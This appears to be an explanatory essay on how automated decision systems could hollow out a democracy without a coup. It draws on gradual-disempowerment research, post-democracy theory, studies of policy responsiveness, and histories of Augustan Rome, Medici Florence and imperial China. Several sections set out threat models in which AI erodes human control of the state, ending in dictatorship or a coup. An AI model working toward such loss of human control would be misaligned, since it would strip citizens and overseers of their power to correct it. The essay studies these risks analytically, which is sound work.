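# How a Democracy Could Hollow Out Through Automation Without a Coup

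## What losing a democracy to automation without a coup would mean

A democracy hollows out when its institutions keep operating lawfully but their decisions lose most of their effect on what the state does. Parties campaign, officials count votes honestly, judges publish rulings and parliament passes a budget, but taxes, benefits, policing and permits are much the same whoever wins.

A democracy could hollow out through automated decision systems, which are software that makes a government decision or prepares it so fully that the official normally just approves it. Many governments already use such systems, and that does not by itself make a state hollow. The worry is that a minister could have full formal authority, which is the legal right to make a decision, but very little working control, which is the practical ability to determine what happens, whoever signs.

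Hollowing out is a matter of degree and has to be measured against a baseline, since no electorate has ever fully controlled its state. Majorities lose in court, and central banks set interest rates that governments dislike. These cases don't count as hollowing out, because courts and central banks are lawful institutions whose terms a later legislature can change. A rough test is to imagine that the last election or big court case had gone the other way, and to ask how much of what the state then did would have been different. In a working democracy, a good deal of it would have been. Colin Crouch's "post-democracy", in which elections and free speech persist but a small elite makes the decisions that matter, is a similar idea, though a state that hollows out through automation may have no such elite in charge.

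### Coups and backsliding

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) classifies the more visible ways to lose a democracy by technique. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Both had become rarer by the time Bermeo wrote, although her coup figures stop in 2014, before the run of coups in West Africa that began in 2020. A slower technique, which Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, had become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one by one, through referendums, statutes and decrees, and can present each change as the voters' wish.

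Turkey and Ecuador are her main examples. In 2010 Turkish voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 a new law gave the justice minister more power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess.

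Executive aggrandizement and hollowing out through automation are both slow and legal. But Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Correa gained the power that courts and legislatures lost, and the transfer was visible in the laws. Automation could hollow out a state while its constitution stayed unamended, its judges stayed in office and its newspapers stayed free, and the chief executive could lose practical control along with everyone else. Bermeo points out that people find it hard to defend a democracy when the situation is fluid and ill-defined. They would find it even harder with no power-hungry leader to vote out and no single law to oppose.

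### How complaints become changes

A hollowed-out state lacks democratic feedback, the process by which harm or discontent among citizens changes what the state does. Explicit feedback comes through channels designed for it, such as elections, courts, petitions and legislative inquiries. Implicit feedback is the pressure on a state that comes from needing its citizens to pay taxes, work, serve as soldiers and officials, and willingly follow the law.

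Explicit feedback works as a chain with five links:

1. Somebody notices a harm.
2. The people it hurts, or others on their behalf, voice it.
3. A court, the press or a legislature takes it up.
4. A body with the authority to do so orders a change.
5. Officials carry the change out.

Correction means the harmful policy stops. Compensation and changes in the law are separate, since a government can pay people for a harm it continues to cause.

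A chain like this is less reliable than any single link in it. If each of the five links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, a complaint would get all the way through 59 percent of the time. At seven times in ten, the figure is 17 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.) Democracies make up for this by letting people try again. Five attempts at 17 percent each give about a 60 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but only if the attempts are independent. If the last link has gone, say because nobody left in the ministry knows how to run the programme any other way, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

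Automation could damage any of the links. Problems are harder to notice when no clerk sees the odd cases pile up and each claimant sees only one letter. The damage can also build slowly. According to *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026), people who rely on a system for long enough get fewer chances to inspect its reasons or handle its exceptions, and the damage may never show up as one bad decision.

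People may also come to depend on AI tools to speak out about harms. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he doubts governments would let the public use AI that was very good at organising protest against them. Officials might keep the full version for themselves and leave everyone else with a weaker one.

At the third link, judges, reporters and legislators have to understand a system well enough to question it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* compares this to representative government. Citizens can leave lawmaking to representatives, but they must still be able to understand, criticise and replace them for the country to be a democracy in more than name.

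This link can also look healthy when it isn't. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes "legitimacy laundering". An agency opens a public register of objections, auditors appear to review them, and the agency uses the legitimacy it gains to hand still more decisions to machines.

A minister whose only advice about the benefits system comes from that system will struggle to know what it should do differently, and so to order a change. In Wiblin's published highlights of the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will gradually become "passthroughs" for AI advice, though he grants that this may help them represent people better in the short run.

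Finally, there can be nobody left who is able to carry out an order. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding lost human expertise would cost so much that no institution could rationally choose to do it. This is a hypothesis, and the paper describes where the threshold lies for any real system as an open research question.

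### Why a state might stop needing its people

The more radical argument concerns implicit feedback. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Duvenaud, give its best-known version in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version of a paper they first released in January 2025. They consider what happens if AI just keeps improving and people keep adopting it, leaving aside sudden takeovers by AI.

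On this account, states serve their citizens partly because elections force them to and partly because they depend on their citizens. A government needs incomes to tax, soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials to administer its laws, who can stall, leak or resign. Nobody designed these dependencies as democratic safeguards, but a government that treats people badly enough will have less revenue, weaker security and a less cooperative civil service.

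AI could supply all three. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, which would leave a state with little incentive to look after its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to the position of oil-funded states. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers, and other software could do the paperwork. Each replacement would be defensible on grounds of cost, speed or safety. The result would be a state that can manage without its people's cooperation, even if nobody intended it. Elections would continue, but citizens would have much less leverage to back up their votes. Voters might remove a government that ignored them, but its successor would inherit the same automated systems and incentives.

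Duvenaud states the first step of the argument strongly, saying that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Pensioners don't fit this view easily. They do little paid work and no soldiering, yet democracies spend enormous sums on them, in large part because they vote. One can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and so have reason to support the spending. Still, the case suggests that explicit feedback, such as voting, has some influence of its own, and that the state's need for citizens would have to fall a long way, for nearly everyone at once, before elections lost most of their effect.

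Kulveit and colleagues also separate relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems, though they may live better than ever. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure their own basic needs. In the future Duvenaud describes, the relative kind comes first. For a long time people enjoy something like luxury apartments while a machine economy grows around them. The frightening phase comes later, when land or energy runs short and they have to compete for it. Hollowing out requires only relative disempowerment, so it could happen in a country that is rich and comfortable.

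Losing a democracy this way need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss as permanent only if people lose both their influence over the direction of their civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing tasks to machines does not meet that standard.

### Could voters simply reverse it?

None of this changes the law. A parliament could still ban a system, tax it, or tell a ministry to hire people again. If things got bad enough, surely some party would win an election by promising that, and it would have the legal power to keep its promise.

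One pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is competition between states. A country that keeps slower human procedures so that its citizens retain their influence may fall behind countries that don't, economically or militarily. Duvenaud says he doesn't particularly fear one party winning power and keeping it, because he expects any party in power to face the same pressure. He predicts that candidates will promise human oversight and fail to deliver it, and that angry voters will then elect the next candidate who promises it. He adds that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

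The economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Economic power shapes what people read and what politicians decide, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. Voters who wanted to reverse course would rely on information, tax revenue and even preferences that automation had already helped to shape.

Competition would make reversal expensive, but not necessarily impossible. Rich democracies have competed for capital for decades while keeping very different levels of tax and welfare spending. Much depends on whether keeping people in charge would slow growth a little or threaten the country's survival, and nobody knows which. Military competition is more worrying than economic competition.

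Duvenaud concedes that AI which truly served its users could help them foresee problems and act together. He calls this the biggest reason for hope, but thinks it is unclear whether it would outweigh the competitive pressures. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who studies how AI could concentrate power, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. This access would help most at the third and fourth links, where a court or a legislature has to question what a ministry's software has done.

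### Hollowing out or dictatorship

Duvenaud's own forecast includes more than hollowing out. He thinks that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a state could not tolerate the civil disobedience it tolerates today and would restrict it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, saw a tension in people losing their power because they had become so good at making trouble, and Duvenaud accepted that description. He also thinks a gradual phase would most likely end in something faster, perhaps a coup, once machines had taken over much of the military's work. But he and his co-authors maintain that people could lose control even without a coup.

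von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also expects dictatorship, and gets there by asking why elites ever shared power in the first place. His literature review turns up three main reasons. Economic growth narrowed inequality, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution. Governments that needed mass armies offered the vote in return, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industry needed educated workers. Fear of an armed populace, a popular fourth explanation, does badly, because gun ownership and democracy hardly correlate across countries. Once established, democracies also seem to have done better at growth, at war and at handling information. One study that von Knebel cites found that GDP per head rises by about 20 percent after a country democratizes.

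Automation could take most of these advantages away. Elites who needed neither workers nor soldiers might see universal suffrage as a burden that brings them no benefit, and AI could let autocrats process information centrally on a scale that Soviet planners never managed. Von Knebel describes an economic path, on which rising inequality turns elites against democracy, and a military path, on which automated weapons and cheap repression let rulers stop relying on their people. On either path, dictatorships could replace democracies, gradually or suddenly. He admits that modern democracy is young, that the samples are small and that there are many confounding factors. The evidence that democracies innovate more, for instance, is mixed.

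Dictatorship and hollowing out are different outcomes that the same cause could produce. On von Knebel's economic path, the rich turn against democracy because voters might take their money. They have that motive only while elections can still redistribute wealth. In a state that had already hollowed out, elections would threaten nobody, and abolishing them would cause trouble for no gain. So dictatorship seems more likely where elections remain powerful while the state's need for its citizens declines, and hollowing out more likely where both decline together.

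### What a scenario can test

Duvenaud has estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, a much broader outcome than the loss of a democracy to automation. Unlike that forecast, an exploratory scenario gives no probability. It follows an imagined country through a sequence of events in enough detail for a reader to check whether each step could follow from the one before, what else would have to be true, and which choices or events are branch points, after which things could go clearly different ways.

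Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to happen. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 percent chance. The individual steps are more useful because researchers can check them against past events. If a scenario requires a ministry to keep enforcing a rule for years after its own lawyers have doubted it, or officials to keep running a system after a court strikes it down, researchers can look for a government where that happened and see what stopped it.

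## Post-democracy: the theory and the evidence

Anyone who says AI could take away citizens' influence over the state is assuming that citizens have a good deal of it now. Several political theorists doubted this around the turn of the century. If they were right, automated decision systems are arriving in states that were already partly hollow, and today's democracies are a poor baseline for measuring the loss.

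### Who gained power, and how

Colin Crouch, a British political sociologist, introduced the word "post-democracy" in *Coping with Post-Democracy*, a pamphlet published by the centre-left Fabian Society in 2000. He expanded it into a book, *Post-Democracy*, published in English in 2004. He explained in an interview with Carrigan (2013), *Five minutes with Colin Crouch*, that he modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial country still makes things, but its energy has moved elsewhere. In a post-democratic country, political energy has moved from parties and parliaments to small circles of politicians and wealthy business people. Crouch thought that Western countries were moving towards this condition but had not reached it. He said in a second interview, Carrigan (2016), *Viewpoint*, that they still had too much lively politics for that.

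Crouch gives two main causes in the preface to *Post-Democracy After the Crises* (2020). Globalisation moved the big economic decisions out of reach of national parliaments, where democracy was strongest. Meanwhile, people stopped identifying with a party through their class or religion. Those loyalties had come out of fights over who could vote and hold office, and once everyone could, the fights became memories of their grandparents' generation. Parties that had lost their loyal public turned to advertising and market research to find out what would sell. Corporate lobbyists, who knew exactly what they wanted, got more and more of the politicians' attention. Crouch doesn't blame anyone for this, including the people who gained from it.

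Peter Mair, an Irish political scientist, put parties at the centre of his account in *Ruling the Void*, published in 2013, two years after his death. In mid-twentieth-century western Europe, a socialist or Catholic party belonged to a network of unions, churches and social clubs, and most of its voters supported it out of settled loyalty rather than choosing it afresh at each election. The party took their demands to the state and brought the state's decisions back to them.

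From the mid-1960s, parties began to seek votes well outside their own communities. Unions, churches and party memberships shrank. Parties replaced their members' money with public funds, and the states that paid them also passed laws on how they should run themselves. Winning office became their main aim, and they treated opposition as a wait for their next turn. Party leaders paid more attention to focus groups than to conference delegates. Parties still picked ministers and organised parliament, but they did less and less to represent people's views. Voters were drifting away at the same time, and Mair insists that the parties' withdrawal and the voters' withdrawal reinforced each other.

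In Peter Mair's account, the winners are a governing class drawn from all the main parties and the experts it hands decisions to. In the extract *Peter Mair on the death of parliamentary democracy*, he recalls that in 1997 Alan Blinder, an economist and former second in command at the US Federal Reserve, proposed extending the central bank's independence to other areas of policy. Tony Blair's colleague Lord Falconer said that taking key decisions out of politics would bring power closer to the people. The arguments were that experts take a longer view than politicians and understand technical questions better. Someone could use these arguments almost word for word to support handing the same decisions to software.

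In *The Politics of Exit* (2014), an admiring review, Wolfgang Streeck complains that Mair never settles why the parties withdrew from their voters. Global markets may have given them no choice, state funding may have been more comfortable than recruiting members, or the voters may have left first. The cause matters for the remedy, because if markets forced the change, a party that rebuilt its membership could still do very little in office.

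The American theorist Sheldon Wolin took a harsher view. In *Inverted Totalitarianism*, an essay published in The Nation in 2003, he argued that corporations and an expanding American state were gaining power together. In his account, campaign money made legislators answer to big companies and the richest citizens. The Democrats moved to the centre and stopped being a real opposition, courts deferred to the government on national security, and a few large companies filtered the news. The system also relied on people's fear of terrorism and of losing a job, a pension or health cover. Wolin called it inverted because the Nazis had kept business subordinate to the regime and the population permanently mobilised, while in the United States, he thought, business dominated government and the system worked best when people felt helpless and stayed at home.

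Wolin's essay has aged worse than Crouch's or Mair's work. He described a society that "hardly votes at all", yet about two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in more than a century. His comparison with Nazi Germany also obscures how much American elections still decided in 2003, including who sat on the courts he criticized. His lasting contribution is the idea that citizens' apathy can be more useful to a government than their enthusiasm.

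### Whose opinions does policy follow?

If these writers are right, the opinions of ordinary people should be a poor predictor of what governments do. American research had found that federal policy agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time, which seems to contradict them. But rich people and lobbyists often want what the majority wants, so a government that listened only to them would also agree with the majority much of the time.

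Gilens and Page tried to separate these influences in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th percentile of income, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent the affluent. They also determined the positions of about forty powerful interest groups and industries, and combined these into a score that rose with the number in favour and fell with the number against.

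They then put all three measures into one statistical model to estimate how much each mattered when the other two stayed the same. When average opinion was considered alone, the predicted chance of adoption was 64 percentage points higher for the most popular proposals than for the least popular. With the affluent and the interest groups in the model, that difference fell to 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The figures for the affluent and the interest groups were still 76 and 56 points. A change had an 18 percent chance of happening when about one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and a 45 percent chance when four in five did.

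Gilens and Page used people at the 90th income percentile as a stand-in for the very rich, whom ordinary surveys hardly ever reach. A household at that percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which fits a pair of senior teachers or engineers better than Crouch's small circle of bankers and ministers. This makes the group an odd basis for newspaper reports that the United States was an oligarchy.

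Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Bashir (2015), using the same data, also found that average Americans won about as often as the affluent when the two disagreed. He pointed out, too, that the original model accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government did.

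A win rate of only 53 percent can conceal a real advantage, because most proposals fail and whoever opposes a proposal wins when it fails. Suppose, using invented adoption rates, that the affluent favoured half of the disputed proposals and the middle favoured the other half, and that the government adopted 33 percent of the first kind and 27 percent of the second. The affluent would then win 53 percent of the time. Their proposals would be about a fifth more likely than the middle's to become policy, which is a meaningful advantage but far short of oligarchy.

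Counting wins also ignores how strongly each group supports a policy, since 51 percent support counts the same as 90 percent. Gilens and Page's model uses that information, but the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated (0.78) that the model has to separate their influence using fairly small differences, which surveys measure badly. An estimate of "little or no independent influence" is therefore less reliable than it looks.

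So the American evidence supports the claim that average citizens have less influence than the affluent much better than the claim that they have none. It also leaves open the possibility that average citizens get most of what they want because the affluent happen to want it too, which would not give them control over policy. If automation left most people dependent on public payments while a minority owned the machines, the two groups would probably disagree much more often, and about much more important issues.

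Campaign money can't be the whole explanation for the American result, because a similar pattern appears in the Netherlands, where private money plays a far smaller part in elections, seats are proportional to votes, and incomes are more equal. Wouter Schakel's *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2021) compared opinion and policy on about 300 issues between 1979 and 2012. Policy followed the preferences of people with high incomes much more closely than those of everyone else, and only the preferences of people with high incomes had an independent effect. The caution about closely related opinions applies here too, but finding a similar pattern in such a different system makes the American result harder to dismiss as a quirk of one dataset.

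### Policy as a thermostat

All these studies take one proposal at a time and ask whether it passed. Christopher Wlezien, one of the critics of the oligarchy reading, had earlier suggested watching policy and opinion over many years, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People seldom know how many billions their government should spend on defence, but they can say whether they want more or less than they are getting. In symbols,

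R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy that the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more. If spending rises and preferences stay put, R should fall, much as a thermostat calls for less heat once a room has warmed up. A responsive government should also raise P when R is high and lower it when R is low.

In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found both movements in the United States, Britain and Canada, although not in every area of spending and not equally strongly in each country. The public noticed changes in spending on the subjects it cared about and adjusted its demands, and later budgets tended to move in the direction it had asked for. This measurable democratic feedback is hard to reconcile with the idea that elections had become a charade.

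The thermostat studies are mostly about spending, so they can miss a bank rescue or the terms of a trade treaty, which are the kind of decisions Crouch had in mind. They also don't show whose demands the government is answering, because rich and poor people's wishes for more or less spending tend to rise and fall together. But they do suggest a way to recognise hollowing out. The public would still ask for less after each increase and more after each cut, but the government would stop adjusting policy in response.

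### Does populism refute the theory?

Crouch and Mair described voters who were bored and parties that sounded alike. Politics was no longer quiet by the end of 2016, after the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election, and the rise of Syriza in Greece and anti-immigration parties across much of Europe.

Crouch had half expected the rise of populism. His original book named xenophobic populism, feminism and environmentalism as the three movements that could still force subjects onto the agenda that elites preferred to avoid. By his own test, populism's success was a sign of democratic life. In *Post-Democracy and Populism* (2019) he accepts this of a movement when it first appears, and he expects uninvited newcomers to be rude. But he argues that a populist leader who claims to speak for "the people" soon treats courts, parliaments and opponents as the people's enemies. Right-wing populists also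 direct anger at foreigners, which spares the local rich, some of whom fund the movement. He concludes that right-wing populism is an extreme extension of post-democracy.

In the 2020 preface to *Post-Democracy After the Crises*, he also admits to mistakes. He had concentrated on moments when citizens seize the agenda and neglected the institutions that protect democracy the rest of the time. He had underestimated xenophobic populism and had not seen that feminism was in part the new politics of the lower and middle classes. He now calls his early hopes for the internet naive, since rich people can pay for thousands of messages that seem to come from different ordinary users.

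The theory is hard to test if both voter apathy and voter revolt count as support for it. The policy that followed a revolt is better evidence, and it differed greatly between two votes held a year apart.

In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the bailout terms offered by the country's creditors. About a week later the Syriza-led government, which had campaigned for a No vote, agreed to a new austerity programme. It is hard to name much in Greek economic policy that a Yes vote would have changed. Greece's banks were shut and relied on emergency credit that the European Central Bank controlled. The government had the formal authority to refuse the terms but very little control over what would happen if it did.

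In June 2016, 52 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, against the advice of the prime minister, most members of parliament and most large companies. Britain left in 2020. If around 640,000 Leave voters had chosen Remain, Britain's trade and migration rules would look quite different today. One objection is that the Leave campaign had its own rich donors and newspapers, and Crouch describes Brexit as a kind of palace coup within the establishment. Even so, when a small elite was divided, voters decided the outcome, and most of the elite had not wanted it.

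Post-democracy describes economic policy well in a country that cannot pay its bills without outside help, but it describes decisions poorly where a state has its own money and its elites disagree.

Mair's claim that parties have become alike also has limits, since Streeck points out that American parties were moving apart while European ones converged. Drawing on the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, he suggests that business money let Republicans ignore the median voter and block new laws. Old laws then lost their effect as the economy changed, which Hacker calls "drift". For example, if nobody raises the minimum wage, inflation cuts its real value every year without a vote. Politics can therefore be loud and bitter while policy hardly responds to anyone.

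Turnout has not fallen as steadily as Mair's account suggests either. In British general elections it dropped from 78 percent in 1992 to 59 percent in 2001, climbed to 69 percent in 2017 and was back at 60 percent in 2024. In a review of *Ruling the Void*, Gordon-Farleigh (2024) thinks that the disengagement Mair described may have given way to "hyper-politics", in which people are more agitated but achieve less than the old mass parties did. That is plausible, since hashtag campaigns have no local branches and no one to negotiate with ministers.

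### Elites still need people

Crouch and Mair are most convincing when they describe how democratic institutions can keep their form after people have lost influence through them. Greek and Italian members of parliament voted for the prime ministers who took over in 2011, although on Crouch's account the alternative was no help with their countries' debts. A party can keep its name, conference and seats for decades after its members have stopped mattering to it. This can happen without anyone breaking a law, and an observer who checked only whether the elections were free would miss it.

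But if a hostile majority did take office despite Crouch's elite or Mair's governing class, the civil service could still carry out different orders. Crouch and Mair describe a weakened connection between voters and the people who govern. Automation could also weaken the connection between the people who govern and what the state does.

Crouch and Wolin also did not imagine a state that could carry out its decisions without people. The bankers Crouch describes needed tax officials to collect the money that rescued them. The corporations and security agencies Wolin describes needed staff who came to work and police who followed orders. Post-democracy therefore left in place most of the implicit feedback that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode.

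The elites in these accounts also spend heavily on persuasion. Parties pay for focus groups and advertising, and billionaires pay for campaigns made to look like popular movements. People don't usually spend that much to influence votes that have no effect. If automation hollowed out a state, one early sign might be that its richest citizens lost interest in who won elections.

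## Rome, Florence and imperial China: governments that kept their old forms

In Rome under Augustus, Florence under the Medici, and China under the Tang and Ming dynasties, offices and ceremonies survived after other people had taken over the decisions. Historians know how these cases turned out, while nobody yet knows how post-democracy ends. The Roman republic never recovered, the Florentine republic came back after sixty years, and Chinese emperors regained some control by opening a second line of communication. None of the three was a modern democracy, and China was not a republic at all, but they show in detail how officeholders can lose power while their offices remain.

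### Rome

Under the Roman republic, citizens' assemblies passed laws and elected magistrates, while the Senate, made up mostly of former magistrates, steered policy and finance. Two consuls headed the government for a year at a time, and each could block the other. Decades of civil war wrecked this system. Octavian, Julius Caesar's adopted son, won the last of the wars at Actium in 31 BC. In *Roman History, 51*, Cassius Dio, a senator writing more than two centuries later, dates Octavian's reign from the day of that battle.

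Rome therefore shows that republican forms can outlive republican power, but not that a republic can lose its power without force. Octavian, whom the Senate later renamed Augustus, was open about his use of force. In the *Res Gestae* (*The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*), an inscription for his tomb, he boasts that he raised a private army at nineteen and that about 500,000 Roman citizens swore an oath to him as soldiers.

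Octavian then turned his military control into something that looked like the old constitution. In 28 BC he cancelled the illegal measures of the civil war years. A gold coin from that year, included among the sources in Győri's *Settlement of 28-27 BC*, credits him with restoring the Roman people's laws and rights. In January 27 BC he told the Senate that he was giving up his powers. He had primed his friends beforehand, and the senators pressed him to stay. He agreed to govern some of the provinces for ten years.

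According to the University of Washington's *The Augustan Settlement of 27 BC Summarized*, Augustus took Gaul, Syria, Egypt and most of Spain, and chose their governors himself. The Senate kept Africa, Asia, Macedonia, Sicily and several others, whose governors drew lots for a one-year posting and usually commanded few troops or none. Cassius Dio points out that Augustus justified keeping the stronger provinces by saying they were dangerous, while the weaker ones he gave back were peaceful. The argument was reasonable, and it also left him with most of the army. His command was limited to ten years, but the Senate extended it five times, and he still held it when he died in AD 14.

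A second settlement, in 23 BC, let Augustus hold power without holding office. He had been consul every year since Actium, which took up one of the two consulships and annoyed ambitious senators. He resigned and chose as his replacement Lucius Sestius, an open admirer of Brutus, one of Caesar's assassins. In return, as Cassius Dio describes, the Senate gave Augustus the powers of a tribune for life and a proconsul's authority that outranked every provincial governor's. Tribunes protected ordinary citizens and could veto other magistrates' actions. Augustus had the veto without being a tribune, so he never had to stand for election or leave at the end of a term.

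Augustus's control depended on money as much as on legal powers. He records spending 860 million sesterces on land for veterans and 400 million on cash rewards for retiring soldiers, when a legionary earned about 900 a year. He also gave the state treasury 150 million in four payments. Public funds were nominally separate from his own, but Cassius Dio says he spent both as he liked. To defy him, the Senate would have needed soldiers and the money to pay them.

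Augustus still depended on many people. Each of his handouts to the common people of Rome reached at least 250,000 men, and he paid for grain when supplies ran short. In terms of the AI argument, explicit feedback through the assemblies was fading, but implicit feedback stayed strong because hungry crowds and unpaid soldiers could still bring down a ruler.

In the best-known line of the *Res Gestae*, Augustus claims that after 27 BC he exceeded everyone in *auctoritas* but had no more *potestas* than his colleagues in each office. As Judaism and Rome's *Res Gestae Divi Augusti, chapter 34* (2022) explains, *potestas* was the legal power that came with an office and *auctoritas* was personal influence and prestige. The claim is defensible for each office taken separately, since as consul he had the same legal powers as the other consul. But nobody else held the powers of several offices at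 once, for life, and with command of an army. In the Greek version, for readers in the eastern provinces who thought of him as a king, he states more bluntly that he handed the Senate and people "rights of ownership" over the state.

Formal authority had therefore moved along with working control. The Senate voted Augustus most of his powers one at a time, under familiar names. Cassius Dio says that nearly all the old offices survived into his own day, while the whole administration followed the wishes of one man. He says emperors collected republican titles so that they would seem to hold only the powers others had granted them. Győri paraphrases a passage in which Dio also complains that rulers now made decisions in secret, so historians could no longer find out what had really happened. Citizens probably couldn't find out either.

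In the translation that Classical Wisdom hosts, the historian Tacitus dates the end of Rome's popular elections to AD 14, the first year of Augustus's successor Tiberius, when the choice of magistrates passed from the assembly to the Senate. Until then the emperor had settled the most important contests, but voters had decided some of the others. The people grumbled a little, and the senators were glad because they no longer had to bribe and flatter voters. If candidates were still paying bribes, votes still had some value more than forty years after Actium.

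In Rome, abolishing elections caused very little trouble, and the candidates gained from it. This counts against the idea that a hollowed-out state would keep its elections because abolishing them brings trouble and no gain. If elections decide only minor posts, few people may be left to defend them when somebody finds them inconvenient.

The Roman republic's best chance of returning came in AD 41, after officers of the imperial guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Senators met to discuss restoring it, and they had the legal standing to try. But after seventy years of keeping up the republic's forms, the Senate no longer had the power to bring it back. The guard had already found Caligula's uncle Claudius and hailed him as emperor, and the Senate's own troops deserted to him within about a day.

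### Florence

The Florentine republic had rules that should have made a takeover by one family almost impossible. Its government, the Signoria, consisted of nine men who lived in the town hall during their two-month terms. Officials drew their names at random from leather bags. A man whose name came up could not serve if he was in debt, had held the post recently or was related to someone already drawn.

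In Florence, a committee voted every few years on which citizens were fit for office, and officials called *accoppiatori* sorted the approved names into bags for the draw. Whoever controlled these two steps could influence who held office without rigging the draw.

In 1433 Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a rich banking family, lost a struggle with a rival faction and was exiled. Late the next summer the draw happened to produce a Signoria of his friends, who called him home. His chief rival gathered armed men but backed down. An assembly of citizens in the main square, with soldiers standing by, then gave emergency powers to a commission. The commission exiled Cosimo's enemies and let the *accoppiatori* put only a few chosen names in the bags for the Signoria, a practice Florentines called election "by hand".

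Florence's government looked much the same under Cosimo de' Medici as it had before. Officials still drew names for the Signoria every two months, and those chosen still moved into the palace and wore crimson coats lined with ermine. The Signoria and the city's councils kept their formal authority, but Cosimo and his allies held control in practice. He headed the Signoria for only three two-month terms in the thirty years before his death in 1464.

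A different draw in 1434 would probably have seated nine men who left Cosimo in exile. Ten years later, a different draw would usually have picked another friend of the Medici. The lottery was as random as before, but its results no longer made much difference. An inspector who watched every draw would have found nothing wrong. A minister's free choice among three options may similarly make little difference if software has already discarded the other thirty.

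The Medici never had complete control. In the mid-1450s the city went back to drawing names for office from full bags, and in 1458 the ruling group needed another assembly under armed guard to bring back election by hand. Much the same happened in 1465 and 1466. Whenever the family's supporters split, the councils could lawfully undo the arrangement, but the family had enough force to restore it. To make the next reversal harder, the Medici and their allies set up new councils, the Hundred in 1458 and the Seventy in 1480, and packed them with reliable men.

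The Medici lost control of Florence within a few days in November 1494. Charles VIII of France marched into Tuscany, and Cosimo's great-grandson Piero surrendered several key fortresses to him without the government's permission. The Signoria, whose members owed their seats to the Medici system, shut Piero out of the palace. A crowd turned on him and he fled. By the end of the year the Florentines had abolished the Medici councils and created a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens to fill the city's offices.

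The republic could return so quickly partly because its citizens had never stopped running it. The Medici had controlled who got the jobs, but they had still needed people who could do them. Hundreds of men had sat in the Signoria, kept its accounts and dealt with its ambassadors, and they knew how the offices worked. Florence was far from the "reversibility threshold" for lost expertise. A ministry that had let software do its work for sixty years might have nobody left who knew how to do it.

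Florence's removal of the Medici in 1494 did not last, and Spanish troops brought the family back in 1512. The Medici lost power again in 1527 and regained it by siege in 1530. Two years later, a new constitution abolished the Signoria and made Alessandro de' Medici a duke. Even the removal in 1494 had taken more than discontent. A foreign invasion and a badly frightened young ruler gave the family's opponents their opening.

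### China: the queue and the first draft

Imperial China had no voters, and the emperor held all formal authority. But he lacked the time to handle every report from a huge territory himself. These reports, which officials called memorials, reached him only through other people, who could gain working control of the government without any change in the law. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Xuechen Niu (2026) of Northern Arizona University uses this history as a model for AI in government. Niu uses the Tang dynasty to illustrate the power to decide what a ruler sees, and the Ming dynasty to show how others can gain power by drafting the documents he signs.

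After the An Lushan rebellion, which began in 755, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders to regional commanders faster than the regular civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. These messengers became Commissioners for Privy Affairs. In time they could move some memorials to the front of the queue and hold others back, which let them influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. In Niu's illustration, a report of famine reaches the emperor after he has approved a military campaign, so the famine plays no part in his decision.

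Controlling the queue of papers cannot explain all of the eunuchs' power, because they also commanded the main palace army. In the ninth century they installed several emperors and killed others. One emperor plotted to destroy them in 835 and failed. They lost their hold only in 903, when a warlord had them massacred, and the dynasty fell four years later. Tang history is decent evidence that controlling a ruler's information is valuable, but poor evidence that it is enough without soldiers.

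In 1380 the Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty, abolished the post of chancellor so that no minister could rival him. He then had to do the chancellor's work himself. By one count, he received 1,660 memorials raising 3,391 matters over eight days in 1384. If he worked twelve hours a day, he had less than two minutes for each matter.

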